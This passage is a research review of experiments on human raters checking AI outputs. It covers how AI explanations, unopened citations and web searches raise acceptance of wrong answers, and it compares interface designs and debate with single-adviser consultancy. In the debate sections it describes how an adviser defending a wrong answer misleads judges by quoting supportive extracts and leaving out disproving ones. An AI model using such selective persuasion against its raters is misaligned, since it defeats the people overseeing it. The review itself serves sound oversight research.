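Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, recruited 162 people online to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about research on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering details such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

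Three groups of 54 people each got a different kind of help. The first could open the full article, the second saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement (correct judgements only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
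| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| *Derived:* false acceptance rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| *Derived:* false rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| *Derived:* discrimination, $d'$ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *Derived:* acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

The derived rows are arithmetic on the paper's averages. Adding the earlier formulas for approval, $p$, and for the share of mistaken verdicts, $e$ (one minus accuracy), removes the false rejection rate and leaves

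$$p + e = \theta + 2(1-\theta)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{p + e - \theta}{2(1-\theta)}.$$

With 70% of answers correct ($\theta = 0.7$), the explanation group's false acceptance rate is $(0.865 + 0.192 - 0.7)/0.6 = 59.5\%$. The same calculation gives 26.3% for the full article and 19.3% for the passages. If the true share of wrong answers was 28% or 32% instead of 30%, these rates would change by at most about two percentage points.

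Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and their results fit the derived rates. The explanation group did worse than the article group by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passage group by 1.78. (The paper names the wrong group in the second comparison.) If the derived gaps of 33 and 40 points are right, the standard deviations are about 28 and 23 points, which is plausible when each person sees only four or five wrong answers. Together with the paper's overall test, these results suggest that the seven-point gap between the article and passage groups could easily be due to chance.

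Accuracy reflected little of this difference. It didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), because most answers were right and the explanation group rejected almost none of the right ones. If half the answers had been wrong, the same error rates would have produced accuracies of 82%, 82% and 69%. People didn't notice the difference either; their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group.

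On these figures, the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers and had little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The explanation group's $d'$ of 1.8 is a rough estimate. It would fall to 1.5 if the group's false rejection rate were 4% rather than 2%.

The AI's instructions probably contributed to the 60%. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they asked the AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also wrote both the right and wrong answers. A model asked to find faults might have done much better.

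Even so, some of the model's explanations contained the conclusion that the answer they were meant to defend was wrong, and the researchers left them in. The 60% is therefore an average over both these explanations and the ones that defended a wrong answer. If the explanations had exposed a third of the wrong answers and nobody had accepted those, people would have accepted 89% of the rest.

The difference between groups came mostly from answers that required synthesis, meaning lists and summaries. On simple answers, which could be checked against a single sentence, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For example, one article described a study in Scotland of the capercaillie, a large grouse, and the planted error placed the study in "Alberta, Canada". The article's main finding was that feeding predators cut nest losses from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks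 per hen by 130%. The planted error for that finding claimed a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings, which is harder to reject without finding the right figures.

On the synthesised answers, people with explanations accepted far more than the other two groups and were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages accepted fewer answers than people with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that the passage group may have preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs didn't cover all of it, which would also explain the group's higher false rejection rate. They call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only nine synthesised answers across three articles.

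### Explanations compared with retrieved text

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found a similar result with errors that the AI made on its own. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and verifying each claim required at least two separate Wikipedia sentences.

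Some people got ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, as a stand-in for web search. Others got an explanation by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, which was given the same paragraphs. Some got both, and others got two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. In the single-explanation condition, the explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of claims.

| Help | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
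|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and single explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was 73% with paragraphs and 74% with the single explanation, compared with 59% for people with no help. The explanation took 1.0 minutes per claim and the paragraphs 2.5. Where the explanation was wrong, 65% of the verdicts agreed with it. Without any help, people got 51% of those same claims wrong, so the explanation added about 14 points to the error rate. (These errors include rejecting true claims as well as accepting false ones.)

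If the accuracies in the table held for other explainers, raters would do better on average with the single explanation than with the paragraphs once the explainer was right more than about 70% of the time. A better model would easily exceed that, and raters would have good reason to prefer its explanations. However, they would still catch fewer of its errors than people who read the paragraphs.

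Giving people both the explanation and the paragraphs did not combine the speed of one with the reliability of the other. People with both took 2.7 minutes, so they seem to have read the paragraphs, but when the explanation was wrong they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people with paragraphs alone. The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only 16 people and only about a fifth of the explanations were wrong.

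One reason may be that the two kinds of help tended to fail on the same claims. For 18.5% of the claims, the retrieved paragraphs lacked some of the evidence. The explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it was incomplete. When evidence was missing, a rater who turned from a bad explanation to the paragraphs was reading the same incomplete material that had misled the AI.

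A second tool is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. A checker that endorses a random 20% of wrong answers will expose most errors, but the same model reading the same text may endorse nearly all of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a related pattern on 122 items where an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on items it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance.

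In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who overcame a wrong explanation when they had only the explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one explanation called a claim false and then stated facts that supported it. When people also had the source paragraphs, they mostly relied on those (64%). Better models will contradict themselves less often, but a source will remain useful however fluent the models become.

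This is a reason to show raters evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also supports doing so, because raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. However, whoever picks the extracts can leave out what matters. Judges who see only the passages debaters quote face the same problem.

### Sources that raters don't open

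Irons and colleagues excluded people who seemed not to use the help. People in the article group had to open each article at least once, and people in the other groups had to open the help for at least four of the five answers. The rates above therefore apply to raters who look at the help they are given, which many people don't do.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of these answers were wrong. The answers included working links, and a button opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

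Of the 199 people, 82 visited a page outside the AI tools for every one of the six questions, and 63 visited none. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of these pages. Yazan and colleagues had removed people who copied every answer and finished in under five minutes, so the share who visited none was probably higher among all participants.

Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website to check its answer (p = 0.92). People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. They were also more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was right and incorrectly when it was wrong.

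Most links go unused in other settings too. In a user study of several commercial chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. They used ChatGPT's references the most, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

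Suppose raters accept 26% of wrong answers when they open the article, as in the CSIRO experiment, and 90% when they don't. If they open it for 12% of answers, they would accept 82% of the wrong ones, even though every rater has access to the article.

A source that people don't open can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer if its presence reassures them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust, even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they weren't randomly assigned to check and may have done so because they already had doubts. The experiment measured trust rather than acceptance of wrong answers, so it shows only that citations could raise false acceptance.

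More attention doesn't guarantee that people will notice a bad citation. In the large experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who saw references spent longer on their first search result and clicked more, but their trust was no lower when that result contained invalid links. Similarly, the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran the code, but on inputs too easy to expose the bugs.

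Having an AI's answer may discourage people from checking other sources. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which everyone could consult outside sources. People given an AI's answer checked facts significantly less than people without one, and did worse. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy among people with the AI, but not enough for them to match people without it.

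### Searches that support the error

Search results may mislead even raters who check an answer online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged popular news articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online first. The articles weren't AI outputs, but the task was close to a rater's.

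| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| Same people before and after a search, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Same people before and after a search, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Same people before and after a search, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
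| Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised acceptance of false articles in every experiment. In the experiments that compared separate groups, it raised acceptance of true articles by more, so people became more willing to believe articles in general but not clearly worse at telling true from false. Searching appeared more harmful in the experiments that asked the same people before and after they searched. Among people who had correctly called a new article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

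Aslett and colleagues think the search results explain why searching raised belief in false articles. In the experiment that required a search, they recorded the top ten Google results. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable. It had no detectable effect among people who saw only very reliable sites. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the increase, because people chose their own search terms, and those whose terms returned unreliable sites may differ in other ways.

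The search terms made a large difference to the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from searches that returned the original article, but when that article was excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did.

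A rater who pastes an AI's sentence into a search engine runs the same risk if the sentence's wording comes from pages that contain the error. The size of the effect may differ, though, because the experiments ran from 2019 to 2021, search engines have changed since, and most AI errors aren't popular news stories that other sites repeat. The gold labels were also uncertain, since professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some articles that people came to believe after a search may therefore have been less clearly false than their labels imply.

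Searching can also improve people's judgments. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants were already sceptical before searching, and the paper reports no comparison with people who rated the videos twice without searching. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that searching usually makes judgments worse.

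AI errors are difficult to catch when the AI took them from the web. Yazan and colleagues tested such errors by using the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call it the first. A rater who looked this up could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot. Many participants said they decided by looking for agreement between sources.

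This may be why the number of ordinary websites people visited didn't predict their accuracy. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI's answers with another. But the association was significant only when the chatbot was right (p = 0.02), not when it was wrong (p = 0.33), so the study provides little evidence that this helps people catch errors. Participants also chose which sources to use, so even the overall association may reflect the kind of person who consults several AI tools.

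## Experiments that vary the interface

A developer who gives raters an AI checker must decide how much of its work to show them. Search results and quotations help raters judge for themselves, but raters can copy a verdict without doing so. In several experiments, showing more of the checker's work made raters more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

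In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, one without AI help and nine with different displays. Each condition had about 72 raters, and each rater saw only one. The results below again cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
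|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |

The figures marked "about" are arithmetic on the paper's other results and could be off by a few points.

Quotations raised raters' accuracy where the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy another seven points where the AI was right but lowered it by about 19 where it was wrong. If agreeing with the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, quotations raised discrimination ($d'$) from about 0.85 to 1.2 and barely changed acceptance bias ($c$). With the reasoning and verdict displayed, $d'$ was about 0.95 and $c$ moved from −0.1 to −0.6. So quotations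 mainly helped raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones, while the AI's conclusions mainly made them more likely to agree with it.

Quotations may be useful even when the AI is wrong, because it can find sound evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The confidence score made little difference. Every score in this set was 62% or lower, and the researchers explained that raters could read it as the chance that the AI's verdict was right. Yet raters who saw the score agreed with roughly half of the wrong verdicts, about as often as raters who saw no score.

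Jain and colleagues conclude that a verdict causes over-reliance when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it appears alone. The claim about verdicts shown alone is weakly supported. A verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy on the AI's errors (p = 0.042), but some displays that narrowly missed significance had almost the same estimated effect.

If the rates in the table held elsewhere, raters would be more accurate with the AI's reasoning and verdict than with quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On sentences where the AI was more confident, raters were more accurate with some of the fuller displays than with quotations. But the AI alone was more accurate on those sentences than raters with any display, so a developer could use its verdicts there directly and have raters check only the doubtful ones.

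The benefit of quotations was also no longer clear in a later round with more practised raters from the same pool. By then, raters without AI help got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, and the full display, which included confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Practice may explain the change, but better raters may also have been more likely to return.

### More agreement with no better judgement

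*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an interface that changes acceptance bias but not discrimination. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with an overall verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the cars. Some also saw one AI verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

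| Shown with the car | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy | *Derived:* $d'$ | *Derived:* $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

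With the fullest display, people followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often than with the simplest, and rejected wrong advice 8.4 points less often. They agreed with the AI more, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong was poor throughout and hardly changed.

Accuracy still rose by five points, because three quarters of the advice was right. If behaviour changed in the same way but only half the advice were right, accuracy would rise by less than one point, and if less than about 47% were right, it would fall. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the fullest display, even though it raised the false acceptance rate from 56% to 65%.

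The evidence is weaker for wrong advice than for right advice. Mishra and colleagues found no detectable difference across the four displays in how people handled wrong advice (p = 0.22). When they pooled the displays with separate verdicts and compared them with the rest, they found a significant drop in rejections, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040). The experiment included only 16 cars on which the AI was wrong, so the effect size could differ with other errors.

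When the two separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them made almost no difference when they disagreed.

People seem to have taken agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. All three verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake three times. In a deployed system, disagreement might be a warning sign, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback, which participants in this experiment did not.

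### Citations that lead to the right page

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with an interface that does show a verdict. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court staff check debt-collection filings against a list of legal requirements before a judge grants a default judgment. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the average case is 55 pages long.

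Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether to mark each requirement as met, explains why, and quotes the filing. Each quotation links to the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible. The software discards any quotation it can't find in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each with a ten-minute limit, about half of them with the assistant.

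Students with the assistant were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and spent 25.9% less time on each. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it avoided.

The filings weren't AI outputs, but reviewing them resembles a rater's job, with the assistant in the role of an AI critic. These are the error rates for the filings themselves:

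| Kind of defect | Defective filings | Defects missed, without → with assistant | Sound filings rejected, without → with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 27% → 18% | 18% → 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 39% → 6% | 7% → 9% |
| Requires an amended filing | 44 | 14% → 11% | 31% → 18% |

Students missed fewer defects of every kind and usually rejected fewer sound filings, so they seem to have become better at telling sound filings from defective ones. The numbers are small, though. The assistant helped students catch one more defect in each of the first and third rows, and six more in the second.

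Students improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%, and errors about the last payment date by 47%. A link to the right page makes such a fact much quicker to check, as the highlighted route sped up checking in the maze experiments. The improvement was not statistically significant when students had to work out who had owned the debt over time, which takes more reasoning.

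The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group had the recommendations without them. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was right about 93% of the time, compared with 88% for students without it and 94% for students with it. Copying every recommendation would have produced most of the gain. The assisted students were more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, usually by one or two percentage points, which suggests that they didn't just copy.

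When a student ran out of time, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could have affected the error rates by itself. This default counts missing judgements as acceptances. For example, if a rater accepts 20% of the wrong outputs they judge but leaves 10% unfinished, a default of "correct" raises the measured false acceptance rate to 28%. A default of "incorrect" would lower it to 18%. A developer can avoid both distortions by recording unfinished items separately.

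### Showing more than one answer

Showing raters alternative answers might lead them to compare the options instead of copying a single suggestion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a simple version of this, in which people saw the two most likely answers according to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

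As mentioned earlier, this help did much less for people on questions the model got wrong. About two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model got right, though these were only 38% of the questions. The second answer helped less than it might have, because people tended to settle on the first even when the second was correct. Randomising the order would stop the model's first choice from always having this advantage, but people might still settle on whichever answer they saw first.

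In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit when an AI gave arguments for and against several answers. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law each post broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw one suggested law, already highlighted, with a reason. A third could read arguments for and against the candidate laws, with none selected in advance. Each person in the two AI groups received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other.

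| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law chosen, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct law chosen, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 4.7-point loss when the AI was right could be due to chance. If that figure is accurate, the arguments would produce more correct choices than a single suggestion if the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time.

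The benefit was greatest when the AI wrongly suggested a closely related law. It was much smaller when the suggested law was irrelevant to the post, since people who saw a single suggestion were already better at rejecting irrelevant laws.

The group that saw arguments also had no answer selected in advance, which could account for part of the gain. Sekwenz and colleagues gave the wrong law the stronger supporting arguments, but some of the other options had only weak or placeholder text. A model that argued well for every option might be harder to judge. People who saw the arguments did not write better reasons for their reports, so they may have chosen better without understanding the law better.

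Showing raters arguments on both sides worked less well in fact-checking. One of Jain and colleagues' displays showed two complete AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters avoided the over-reliance seen when the AI argued for a single verdict, but they got only 64.9% right overall, no better than without help. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue both sides.

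### Splitting the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested a way to reduce the amount of human input needed. GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of almost nine smaller ones and answered them all. People then answered the ones on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the answers into a final one.

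The change in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories, 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 on questions that required a web search. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on tests of whether an AI or a person was being deceptive. Some datasets supplied fewer than 20 of the 122 questions, so the figures for each dataset are unreliable.

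The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human judgement, because people received only 0.5% of the smaller questions about the stories. Nearly all of it must have come from the model working through the question in steps. On the web-search questions, where people received almost half of the smaller questions, the gain was 10 points.

The failure on deception shows a risk of using a model to choose what people check. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model might generate questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Raters can then answer every smaller question correctly and still miss an error that none of the questions covers.

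Unlike the display of two answers, this method didn't help people more on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. The paper suggests this is because participants didn't see the model's answers. But according to its description of the method, they did, so the explanation is doubtful.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A developer can also withhold an AI's advice until the rater commits to an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied methods of this kind, called cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept the advice. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues note that this reduction requires more effort.

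The alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues also found less over-reliance among people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Their over-reliance was 15 points lower with timers on the screen, but only five points lower without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither result shows that they were better at telling right advice from wrong, since people who answer first may be warier of any advice.

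People who have already answered may also hold on to their own mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI were reluctant to take its advice even when it was right. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much of this reluctance came from answering first.

The method works by exposing disagreements between the rater and the AI, which become a weaker sign of AI error as the AI improves. Suppose a rater working alone correctly answers 70% of the questions the AI gets right, and repeats the AI's mistake on 20% of the questions it gets wrong. If 30 of 100 AI answers are wrong, the rater disagrees with 24 wrong answers and 21 right ones, so just over half of the disagreements reveal an AI error. If only ten are wrong, the rater disagrees with eight wrong answers and 27 right ones, so fewer than a quarter of the disagreements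 do. A rater who learns that the AI is usually right when they disagree may stop looking into the disagreements.

Raters can also record a first judgment either before they see an AI critique or before they see the output itself. Holding back the critique adds little work, but raters will already have read the output, including any misleading argument in it. To avoid that influence, they would have to answer the original question before seeing the output. This would mean doing the whole task themselves, which takes longer and is impossible when the task is too hard for them.

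## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source

Raters who can't work out an answer themselves depend on what a better-informed adviser chooses to tell them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation using science-fiction stories, typically about 27,700 characters long. Advisers read the story, but the judge could not. The judge saw a question about it and two answers, one of them right, and had only what the advisers wrote to help choose between them. This imitates a rater judging an AI system that knows more than the rater does.

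In *consultancy*, one adviser defends a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In *debate*, two advisers argue against each other, each defending one of the two answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, assuming that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Advisers could quote short extracts, and the software highlighted any that matched the story word for word. Judges could therefore trust that highlighted quotations were accurate, but not that advisers had selected them fairly. In each round, judges could ask questions. They also stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then either continued or stopped.

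### Advisers with and without an opponent

The 19 participants, mostly experienced debaters at New York University, took turns as advisers and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

If half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. In a debate, every mistaken verdict accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, so both error rates were 16%. Adding an opponent therefore cut false acceptances from 40% to 16%, while false rejections rose from about 12% to 16%, a change that could be due to chance. A judge who tends to believe advisers is easily misled by a consultant who is wrong, but in a debate that tendency favours neither side.

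The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't fully randomised. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with AI advisers and 21 screened human judges. The advisers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the software generated 16 versions and kept the one that a model playing the judge's part found most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a different set of questions, judges who saw no advice at all were right 60% of the time. (Wen and colleagues later trained one of their reward models on verdicts from this experiment.)

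These AI results come from models that are now old. In 2023, Michael and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as an adviser and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers in consultancies, where judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. By 2024, Khan and colleagues found that consultants defending wrong answers misled people. When they used weaker models, the consultants misled people less, but judges also did worse in debates. More persuasive advisers therefore seem to make consultancy less reliable and debate more reliable, although the weaker models argued about different questions.

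### What judges could not get the consultant to reveal

Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every mistaken verdict and recorded its causes, sometimes more than one. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 14%, the judge accepted the wrong answer even though the consultant offered no plausible evidence for it, and in 11% the judge misread the exchange or missed something important in it.

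More care might have prevented many of the errors in the last two groups, but probably few of those in the first. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out those that disproved it. The judge then saw no contrary evidence and couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it. Lang and colleagues' rater faces the same ambiguity when a log shows no errors.

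An opponent who has read the story removes some of that ambiguity, because the opponent gains by quoting what the other side left out. Judges' mistakes in debates were usually caused by the debater defending the correct answer choosing poor quotations (67% of mistaken verdicts). Michael and colleagues found the same two main causes of mistakes with human advisers. The judge couldn't extract the evidence in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, and the debater defending the correct answer failed to use available evidence in 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts. Each of these last two percentages is based on only about 25 mistakes.

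In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were about as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they could only read a finished transcript.

Some debate errors did come from judges who stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by the score

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Apart from the charge for continuing, a judge who is 90% sure, and right to be, expects a score of −0.47. At 95% the expected score is −0.29. A round that took the judge from 90% to 95% would therefore gain 0.18 at a cost of 0.05. Despite this, a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts came after a single round.

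Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24 on this scale, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying "50:50" at the start and stopping immediately. They were right 74% of the time, but they made too many confident mistakes, which the scoring rule penalizes heavily.

Debates also took fewer rounds than consultancies (2.7 versus 4.0 on average) and revealed less of the story (3.5% versus 5.8%). Wen and colleagues' readers had time to read perhaps a fifth of a story from the same dataset, yet they were right only 57% to 59% of the time even before RLHF. The comparison is loose because the judges, questions and advisers all differed, but it suggests that a rater may gain more from a few relevant sentences than from more text.

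### Hurried judges who could open the story

Two earlier experiments on the same dataset found no benefit from debate. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the whole story on the screen. Some also saw quotations that writers had chosen to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and the writers' arguments. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer.

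Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. On the half of the questions with the most thoroughly tested wrong answers, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments were unhelpful because neither writer had replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges, chosen for doing well in a pilot study, were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first round and 72.2% with both. These differences could be due to chance.

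| | Parrish and colleagues, one round | Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What judges could read | Whole story | Whole story | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Time limit | 90 seconds, plus 30 to answer | 5 minutes | None, but a small penalty per round | None |
| Advisers | Writers working separately | Writers, with counter-arguments | People in a live exchange | GPT-4-Turbo, three rounds |
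| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 people, mostly debaters | 21 screened annotators |
| Debate compared with | The same quotations without arguments | The same quotations without arguments | One adviser | One adviser, or no advice |

The last row largely reconciles the results. Parrish and colleagues' comparison group already had quotations chosen by both sides, which contain much of the information a debate supplies, so their experiments tested whether arguments add anything to those quotations. Michael, Khan and their colleagues tested whether a second adviser adds anything to the first. The two sets of results can both be right. When Khan and colleagues tried different displays on an AI judge, quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment showed a similar pattern.

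The number of rounds probably explains less. The second round added nothing in Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

A slightly longer time limit did not help either. In pilot rounds for the first experiment, changing the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference. A judge can read only about a tenth of a 5,000-word story in 120 seconds, so under all three limits judges had to search for clues instead of reading the story. Most judges in the main experiment submitted an answer before the 90 seconds ran out.

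The second experiment also changed the reward for abstaining. At first, judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and later the threshold was 75%. Among judges who had read both rounds of arguments, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3% and right answers from 72.2% to 64.7%, so they lost about one right answer for each wrong one they avoided. Abstaining at random would have lost three or four, which suggests the judges had some idea of which verdicts were doubtful. The researchers changed the threshold partway through instead of assigning it at random, so practice could also have contributed.

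### Judges who already have an opinion

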